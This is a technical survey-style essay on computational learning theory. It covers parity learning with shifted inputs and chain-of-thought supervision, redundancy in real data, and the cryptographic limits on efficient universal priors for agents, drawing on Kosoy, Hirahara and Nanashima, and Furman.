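A change in the inputs can give even a lone parity the correlations it lacks, as the biased bits of Malach and colleagues showed. Suppose the bits are independent, each has mean μ, and the label y is the product of k hidden bits. Then y·xᵢ is a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is hidden, and of k + 1 bits if it is not. The average of a product of independent bits is the product of their averages, so the average of y·xᵢ is

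μ^(k−1) if bit i is hidden, and μ^(k+1) if it is not

For uniformly random bits, μ is 0 and both averages vanish. For k = 25, other values of μ give:

| μ | Hidden bits | Other bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.00000006 | 0.000000015 |
| 0.96 | 0.375 | 0.346 |

The gap is largest when μ² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), which for k = 25 means μ ≈ 0.96. At this value each bit is −1 only 2% of the time. With 50 bits, about 37% of inputs contain exactly one −1, and the label of such an input shows whether that bit is one of the hidden ones. On average, it takes about 600 examples for every bit to appear as the only −1 at least once.

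Malach and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same mixture of biased and uniform inputs. In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) keep the test inputs uniform and change only the training inputs. They call a mismatch between training and test data positive when it makes learning easier, although theorists usually treat such mismatches as a nuisance. They argue that the main benefit of a positive shift is to reduce computation rather than the number of examples.

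They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on the parity of 25 out of 50 bits, one of about 10^14 such parities. Half of the training inputs were uniform and half had μ = 0.96. After a million steps of ordinary SGD, the network predicted the parity well on uniform inputs, even when 5% of the training labels were wrong. Training only on uniform inputs failed. So did training only on biased inputs, probably because those contain so few −1s that the network can fit them without learning to compute the parity of a typical input.

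Medvedev and colleagues also prove that a simple algorithm can learn any noisy parity on d bits from about d² log d examples drawn from a similar mixture. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the same problem on uniform inputs.

How much a shift in the training inputs can achieve depends on who chooses them. Someone who knows the target function can hide a description of it in the inputs. Medvedev and colleagues show that a specially built network can then learn any function that a small circuit can compute, by decoding the description and ignoring the labels. They regard this as cheating, and leave open whether an ordinary network could learn every such function from suitably chosen inputs without a hidden description. In his talk *Is A Good Input Distribution All You Need?*, Srebro suggested that all functions may be easy to learn with the right inputs.

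The limits are clearer if the training distribution may depend on the class of targets but not on the particular target. Choosing such a distribution at random is about as powerful as making membership queries fixed in advance. Those queries are enough to learn parities, and small DNF formulas if the test inputs are uniform, but not all small circuits, since Kharitonov's are hard to learn even with queries that depend on earlier answers. So this explanation also passes the stricter test, because it does not predict that gradient descent can learn pseudorandom functions.

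### Showing the working

Training examples can also contain more than the final answer. Suppose that each example of a parity includes the running product after every hidden bit:

z₁ = x_a, z₂ = z₁·x_b, z₃ = z₂·x_c, and so on

Each entry after the first is now a parity of only two earlier ones. For instance, the average of z₂·z₁·xᵢ is 1 if i = b and 0 otherwise. With 30 hidden bits out of 60, the learner computes 60 averages for each of 30 steps, or 1,800 in all, instead of searching through 10^17 subsets.

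Language models can write out intermediate steps of this kind, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2024 Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity in this way. The steps multiply the hidden bits in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. For eight hidden bits this makes seven two-bit problems. In each, the transformer only has to learn which two earlier entries to look at. It then averages them. The average is 0 if the entries differ and 1 or −1 if they are equal, so a fixed function can turn it into their product. If training supplies the correct earlier results, a single gradient step is enough.

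*Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (Yin, Banerjee and Singh, 2025) shows how fragile this method is. If half of the labels for a single step are wrong, that step becomes pure noise and the final answer fails. With k hidden bits there are k − 1 steps, so the method can fail when only 1/(2(k − 1)) of all step labels are wrong, which is 0.8% for k = 64. This is a worst case, in which all the errors fall on one step. According to the paper's theorem, random errors spread evenly over the steps would do much less harm in large problems.

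Their second finding is that helpful inputs and intermediate steps can interfere with each other. Training data in which the hidden bits are sometimes all equal makes those bits easy to find without intermediate steps, but makes training worse when intermediate steps are included. If the hidden bits are always equal, training with intermediate steps fails completely. Every product of two hidden bits is then 1, and so is every later step, so the values don't show which entries belong together.

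A model that has to write out every step is also slow. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, study how a network can learn to skip the steps. They first train a simplified one-layer transformer on parity with all the running products, then remove these from the examples one at a time, starting with the first. At each stage, the network has to directly compute a product one bit longer than the last, so it learns a staircase of targets: x_a, then x_a·x_b, then x_a·x_b·x_c. They prove that the network learns, in polynomial time, to compute the whole parity in one step. The proof relies on an activation function that already computes parity from a count of ones, and on rounding the weights after each stage.

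The running products don't have to be removed gradually. In one experiment, a ReLU network was trained to compute a 12-bit parity from 25 input bits, with 10% of the labels wrong. At test time it received only the bits. It failed when training never included the running products, even though the problem is small, with only 5.2 million possible subsets. It succeeded when the products were included at first and gradually removed, and also when each training example was missing a random number of them.

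Transformers behaved similarly when Tsilivis and colleagues trained them to add up to 25 numbers modulo n. They failed to learn from final totals alone, but learned from a mix of examples that showed different amounts of the working, as long as each example also indicated how long the answer should be. The same model could then give the total directly or write out its working. Models that had gradually learned to skip the steps and answer directly were often much less accurate on sequences with unusual totals. A model trained on the mix did better on such sequences when it wrote out all its working.

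Some of the intermediate steps have to be visible, however. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study a simple text generator in which a single logistic neuron reads the last d bits and gives the probability that the next bit is 1. The generator draws that bit at random, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. If the learner sees whole sequences, each generated bit is a labelled example for the same neuron, and because the neuron's usual loss is convex, learning takes polynomial time. If the learner sees only the starting bits and the last one, no efficient learner works for all sequence lengths up to d, unless noisy parity is easy to learn. This holds even if the learner is improper and only has to reach a fixed level of accuracy.

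The final bits contain enough information to learn from. For sequences of d² bits, a learner with unlimited time needs only about d times as many examples when it sees just the last bit of each sequence as when it sees the whole sequence.

### Evidence from real data

Some of these properties can be checked on natural data. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz reported that small patches of the images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs, correlate with the label, which is direct evidence for the lowest level of a hierarchy. Abbe and colleagues cite experiments on many real datasets in which simple networks first fitted a linear classifier and then improved on it. If a linear classifier beats guessing, individual inputs must carry some information about the label, so these tasks have at least the first step of a staircase. The experiments don't show that the later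 steps are small. Training on a target such as x₁ plus a parity of 20 other bits would also begin with a linear fit, but would then stall.

Researchers have also estimated how many dimensions real inputs vary along. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, cite estimates of about 15 for MNIST and about 50 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure is far lower than the one Kiani and colleagues found, so such estimates depend heavily on the method. Low dimension alone also doesn't make a task easy to learn, since Kiani and colleagues' winding curve is hard to learn and has only one dimension.

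Cornacchia and Massoulié study a more specific property, redundancy. In their model, a few hidden bits determine the label, and each of the d inputs is a noisy copy of one of them. If 100 inputs copy the same hidden bit, the learner can recover it almost perfectly from their sum, so it does not have to find one relevant input among many. If the copies are good enough, a network with one hidden layer can learn any function of the hidden bits, even their parity, and the number of examples grows only as log² d. But the network width in their proof doubles with each hidden bit, so redundancy does not help with a parity of many hidden bits.

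They tested this on measurements of gene activity in about 12,000 blood cells, where many genes rise and fall together. A network had to distinguish three types of cell using the activity of the d most variable genes. For a given number of training cells, its accuracy was nearly the same for every d of 200 or more. This fits the theory, but the test is weak because the three types already form well-separated clusters.

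The rest of the case is mostly inferred from the fact that networks succeed. Networks learn to recognise photographs but not large parities, so photographs must have some structure that networks can use. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't identify the structure. It would be circular to say that photographs must form a staircase because networks learn them. The leap is also hard to measure on photographs, because its definition assumes independent inputs, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

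The evidence that ordinary training data contain helpful shifts or intermediate steps is also indirect. Medvedev and colleagues point out that much of the current progress in practice comes from finding better training data rather than new algorithms. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that natural text, in which some explanations are long and others short, may help in the same way as their mix of examples. Both suggestions are plausible, but the two papers' experiments use only artificial tasks, such as parities and counters.

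## What must a theory of efficient learning agents give up?

Nobody has yet identified the structure that makes photographs and text learnable. Theorists of intelligent agents (systems that learn a model of their surroundings and use it to plan) face the same problem, but they start from an ideal learner. This learner can find any pattern a computer can produce, but it takes far too long to run. The hardness results limit how much anyone can speed it up.

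Ray Solomonoff described this learner in the 1960s. It gives every computer program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. The programs use a format in which none is the beginning of another, so their weights sum to at most 1. To predict the next symbol, the learner takes a weighted vote among the programs whose output matches the data so far.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces a sequence of bits. A learner predicts each bit by a weighted vote among all programs that match the bits so far. An n-bit program has weight 2^(−n), and the weights initially sum to at most 1. Each wrong prediction rules out programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never ruled out, so the remaining weight never falls below 2^(−1,000), and the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

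Nobody can compute these votes exactly, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. In *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) use a bounded version. They feed t random bits to a universal computer, stop it after t steps, and take the distribution of its output as the prior. A computer can find every probability under this prior by trying all 2^t inputs, but for t = 100 there are about 10^30 of them. Other priors that account for running time, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, typically have the same problem. A better algorithm might avoid the exhaustive search, but whether one exists depends on cryptography.

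### Four requirements

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, asks for a prior that an efficient agent could actually use. Her "frugal universal prior" has to meet four requirements:

1. It gives higher probability to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
2. It is rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal way to act.
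4. If no action does irreversible damage, an efficient algorithm can learn to act well, with a good regret bound.

Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. Efficient learners with regret bounds exist for some priors, such as those over environments with a small number of states. But Kosoy points out that these priors are too limited to model the real world and usually don't favour simple hypotheses.

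No agent can guarantee regret that grows only as a fixed power of the length of the hypothesis. Kosoy shows this with an environment that gives a reward only after the agent types the right n-bit password. Describing the environment takes about n bits, and an agent that knows the password needs about n steps. An agent that doesn't know it has to guess, which takes about half a trillion attempts on average for a 40-bit password. Unlimited computing power would not help, because a wrong guess reveals almost nothing. A realistic bound must make an exception for such environments.

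### Why the requirements conflict

If "rich" means that the prior contains every environment with a short, fast program, the third requirement already fails as long as one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute, but no efficient algorithm can invert them on random inputs. For example, an environment could pick a random r, show the agent g(r) for a one-way function g, and reward any input that g maps to g(r). This environment has a short, fast program, but finding the best action requires inverting g.

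We could keep only the environments in which planning is easy. The fourth requirement then fails, as a guessing game shows. In each round, the agent sees a random input x, guesses the bit f_s(x), earns a point if it is right, and then sees the correct answer. Here f_s is a pseudorandom function with a random secret key s, and such functions exist if one-way functions do. No action does lasting damage, each round gives the agent a new labelled example, and an agent that knows s can play perfectly.

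An efficient learner cannot guarantee regret of at most √(KT) after T rounds, where K is the length in bits of the game's program, including the key. This bound is a natural one to hope for because, as Kosoy notes, regret in simpler problems grows as the square root of the information to be learned. If K is 1,000, a learner that met the bound would make at most 10,000 wrong guesses in 100,000 rounds, so it would be right at least 90% of the time. But no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function noticeably better than a coin toss. The same argument rules out any bound that is polynomial in K and grows more slowly than T.

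The bound must depend on the hypothesis's length, not its weight. A 1,000-bit hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−1,000), so a bound that depends on weight could allow the learner 2^1,000 steps, enough to try every key. Solomonoff's mistake bound is so strong because it depends on length.

A guarantee that holds only on average over the prior also fails, but by much less. Summed over all keys, the program's prior weight is that of the program without its key, which stays fixed as the keys get longer. If the program without its key takes 300 bits, an efficient agent's average loss per round can never fall much below 2^(−301). So the agent can't match the ideal one even in the limit, though the difference is too small to notice unless the agent has good evidence that it is playing the guessing game, because the game then has most of the weight.

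### A world without one-way functions

If one-way functions did not exist, efficient prediction would be possible. Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin suggested this in 1990 without giving the details, which Hirahara and Nanashima supply. They call the method universal extrapolation. One version works as follows:

1. Define a function that takes a random seed, runs the universal computer on it for t steps, and returns the first part of the output, as long as the data seen so far.
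2. This function is easy to compute. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can invert it on typical outputs, and can even choose almost evenly among all the seeds that give a particular output.
3. Use that algorithm to find a seed that reproduces the observed data. Whatever the computer prints next is the prediction.

This predicts according to the bounded prior, but the data come from an unknown source. Suppose a d-bit program generates them from random bits. A random seed starts with that program with probability about 2^(−d), so the prior gives every outcome at least 2^(−d) times its true probability, up to a constant in the exponent. The divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, summed over all m symbols, is therefore at most about d bits. For d = 1,000 and m = 100,000, that is 0.01 bits per symbol, which means the predicted probabilities are off by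 at most about six percentage points on average.

The method is efficient only for typical data, because its running time can grow exponentially with the computational depth of the source's secret information. A string is deep if it has a short program but every short program for it takes very long to run. Efficient processes almost never produce deep strings. With a time limit of a million steps, the chance of a depth above 60 is about one in a trillion, ignoring a constant factor.

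Hirahara and Nanashima prove that efficient prediction of this kind is possible if and only if no one-way functions exist, not even ones that are secure at infinitely many input lengths but not all. They also find that many learning tasks are either all efficiently solvable or all not. If an efficient algorithm can weakly learn typical small circuits from membership queries on uniform inputs, then efficient algorithms can also learn, on average, from noisy labels and unknown input distributions.

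All this concerns prediction, but an agent also has to plan. Even if one-way functions don't exist, typical NP problems could still be hard, a possibility that Impagliazzo named Pessiland. Hirahara and Nanashima note that in Pessiland, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which plans with Solomonoff's prior, would have to solve optimisation problems that may be intractable. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions do exist, so a theory of agents has to weaken one of the four requirements.

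### A more restricted language

The most direct way to avoid the hardness results is to measure simplicity in a language that can't describe pseudorandom functions briefly. The language still has to describe large models, because 20 objects with ten states each already have 10^20 joint states. Kosoy therefore looks for compositional languages, which build large models out of small parts. One candidate from 2023 has two operations, one that combines parts that don't interact and one that nests fast processes inside slow ones. A computer can find the best policy for a model in time polynomial in the length of the model's description, but Kosoy lists regret bounds for this language as future work.

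Kosoy's recent papers start with an easier problem, predicting a sequence without noise or actions. In *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026), she measures a sequence's complexity by the size of its smallest straight-line program, a list of rules that each join earlier strings into a new one. If the first rule is A = ab and every later rule doubles the previous string, 30 rules produce more than a billion symbols. Her algorithms are efficient, and their mistake bounds depend on complexity measures of this kind.

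*Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) uses programs that interleave strings instead of joining them. In the simplest case, such a program finds the symbol at position t by reading the binary digits of t from right to left. The program's complexity is the largest number of memory states it needs at any digit.

By this measure, parities are simple. Let the symbol at position t be the parity of a hidden subset of the binary digits of t. The program only has to remember whether it has counted an odd or even number of ones, so two states are enough. If the subset contains the first and last of three digits, the sequence is

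0101 1010

The second half is the first half with every bit flipped. If the subset had not contained the first digit, the second half would have repeated the first. Each time the sequence doubles in length, the new half is either an exact copy or a flipped copy of everything before it, and its first symbol shows which. A learner that uses this pattern makes at most 40 mistakes on a parity of 40 digits, whose sequence is about a trillion symbols long. Kosoy's predictor isn't given the pattern, but the number of its mistakes still grows only as a power of the logarithm of the length.

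This does not contradict the SQ lower bounds for parity, because the predictor receives individual symbols rather than averages, and the positions arrive in counting order. Positions 1, 2, 4 and 8 each have a single 1 in binary, so each tests one digit.

The language loses short descriptions of the outputs of pseudorandom functions. An efficient predictor gets about half of the bits f_s(0), f_s(1), f_s(2), ... wrong. If its number of mistakes is at most the sequence's complexity times a power of the logarithm of the sequence's length, the complexity must be almost proportional to the length. In this language, a million of these bits must therefore be nearly as complex as a million coin tosses, although an ordinary program of perhaps 1,000 bits can produce them.

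Kosoy also found a possible trade-off between expressiveness and efficiency among the restricted languages. A more expressive language from earlier in the series has a polynomial-time predictor, but without a meaningful bound on its memory. The less expressive interleaving programs allow a predictor that runs in nearly linear time on highly structured sequences and needs very little memory. She leaves open whether this efficiency requires giving up expressiveness, but efficient learners must give up pseudorandom functions if one-way functions exist.

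This approach has the firmest theorems so far, but it is still far from meeting the second requirement, because real data are noisy and an agent's actions change what it sees next. We also don't know whether text or images are simple by any of these measures.

### A weaker guarantee

An agent could also keep a small set of hypotheses and accept that the true environment may not be among them. Kosoy describes regret bounds with an extra term proportional to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. In the guessing game, an agent might believe that every answer is a coin toss. This belief is false, but an agent that holds it does about as well as any efficient agent can, because none can do noticeably better than guessing.

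This works for ciphers because they look like pure noise. Data that fit a simple hypothesis imperfectly are harder to handle. If random K-SAT is hard to refute, it can be computationally infeasible to guarantee that the agent will do almost as well as its best hypothesis, even when every hypothesis is a single halfspace.

Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe only part of the environment, and the agent prepares for the worst case in the rest. An agent could then model the people who send encrypted messages without modelling the ciphertext. The approach has regret bounds for some simple problems, but in 2023 she still listed how much computation learning requires in that setting as a topic to study.

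### Learning by running programs

An agent might also learn about computations by running programs and observing what they return. Kosoy calls such agents metacognitive, and hopes they could use what they learn to plan better and improve their own learning. She starts from algorithms that learn finite automata by running them on chosen inputs and receiving counterexamples to wrong guesses. An agent often doesn't need a separate source of counterexamples, because each wrong prediction it makes is one.

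The number of queries these algorithms need is polynomial in the number of states. That is too many for compositional models, since a model with 40 two-state parts has about a trillion joint states. Kosoy wants the number of queries to grow with the length of the description instead, but how to achieve this is an open problem.

Running programs doesn't help the agent with the guessing game. It can run f with keys it makes up, but the true key exists only in the environment. Being able to choose the inputs x wouldn't help either, because pseudorandom functions are designed to withstand such queries.

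*The subset parity learning problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an advanced language model might find the hidden subset in a parity problem by using mathematics it has read about, rather than through gradient updates on examples. A model that can write and run code needs only Gaussian elimination. So the SQ bounds limit what gradient descent can put into a network's weights from parity examples, but not what the trained model can then work out, while the cryptographic bounds limit both.

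### Has deep learning already found such a prior?

Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning algorithms such as transformers already learn a frugal universal prior. If so, a theory of deep learning would reveal what that prior is. She does not make developing such a theory her priority because academic researchers already give the subject a lot of attention, and because a breakthrough could make AI systems much more capable, which she regards as a risk.

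In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy says that neural networks provably cannot always learn other neural networks. She thinks they succeed on real problems because the world has some special property, or because they learn some class of hypotheses that covers much of the world. Nobody has a mathematical description of that class. But if networks efficiently learn everything in it, the hardness results imply that it excludes pseudorandom functions and many networks with a single hidden layer.

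Zach Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) proposes that training searches for simple programs built from reusable parts, somewhat as Solomonoff's learner does but in a feasible amount of time. His main evidence comes from looking inside trained networks. A transformer trained on modular addition had learned a trigonometric algorithm, and an image classifier detected cars by combining detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Simplicity could come from what Furman calls degeneracies, directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. For example, if some neurons never fire, the network behaves like a smaller one.

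This evidence shows that networks can learn program-like solutions, but not how gradient descent finds them. Furman recognises that this is unsolved, because no one knows how to search efficiently for short programs even when that is the explicit aim. He grants that SGD will practically never find a pseudorandom function and that it struggles with parities. He suspects that training builds programs step by step instead of searching through a list of them. That would fit the evidence about staircases and explain why a parity is so hard to learn when no smaller steps lead up to it. A favourable loss surface alone would not be enough, since tree tensor networks have no bad minimum-norm minima and still can't learn every parity efficiently.

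So if deep learning approximates Solomonoff's learner, it does so only for some short programs, and the proposal still leaves open which ones. One commenter on Furman's post raises the related objection that architecture should make little difference if a preference for simplicity were all that mattered, yet it seems to matter in practice. The hardness results support this objection because they show that no efficient learner can favour all simple programs equally.

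The same commenter asks whether it would be clearer to talk about simple functions than about short programs, since all networks of a given architecture have equally long descriptions. Furman replies that two networks can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training. The learner has access only to its current network, so how that network computes the function affects what it can learn next.

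A researcher trained in program synthesis complains instead that the thesis is close to trivial because every learned function is a program. Furman answers that polynomial regression also learns functions, but no one would describe it as a search through all programs. He is surprised that gradient descent seems biased toward simple programs, although nobody designed it to be.

### Does SGD approximate Bayesian inference?

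Some researchers explain SGD's tendency to find simple functions by arguing that SGD behaves like Bayesian inference over the weights. A Bayesian learner starts with a distribution over all settings of the weights, discards those that don't fit the data, and samples from the rest. This sampling favors simple functions if more settings compute them than compute complex ones.

Such a learner can find parities from few examples, for the same reason that exhaustive search can identify a good network from a modest number of examples. Even if only a fraction 2^(−1,000) of the settings compute the target, after 7,000 random examples the sampled network is almost certainly wrong on at most 10% of inputs. But finding that network among so many settings may take exponential time.

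*The subset parity learning problem* uses this gap to argue that SGD can't match Bayesian inference in general. On parities of many bits, the Bayesian learner succeeds, while the gradient signal is too weak for SGD to learn from. The post's claim that this holds for every architecture and batch size goes too far, since Abbe and Sandon's specially built networks learn parity by SGD on one example at a time. Pseudorandom functions are a safer example because a network can have the key in its weights, so a Bayesian learner finds it, but no efficient training procedure can do the same if one-way functions exist.

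The argument does not show that SGD and Bayesian inference differ on real tasks. According to the LessWrong post, language models may miss the best solutions to problems that involve parity-like reasoning, but real tasks may not require such reasoning. The post also says it is reasonable to treat SGD and Bayesian inference as nearly the same when studying a single basin of the loss surface or a simple circuit inside a network. Furman thinks there is a good chance that a Bayesian account provides about 80% of the explanation, and that the rest depends on how training moves through the weights.
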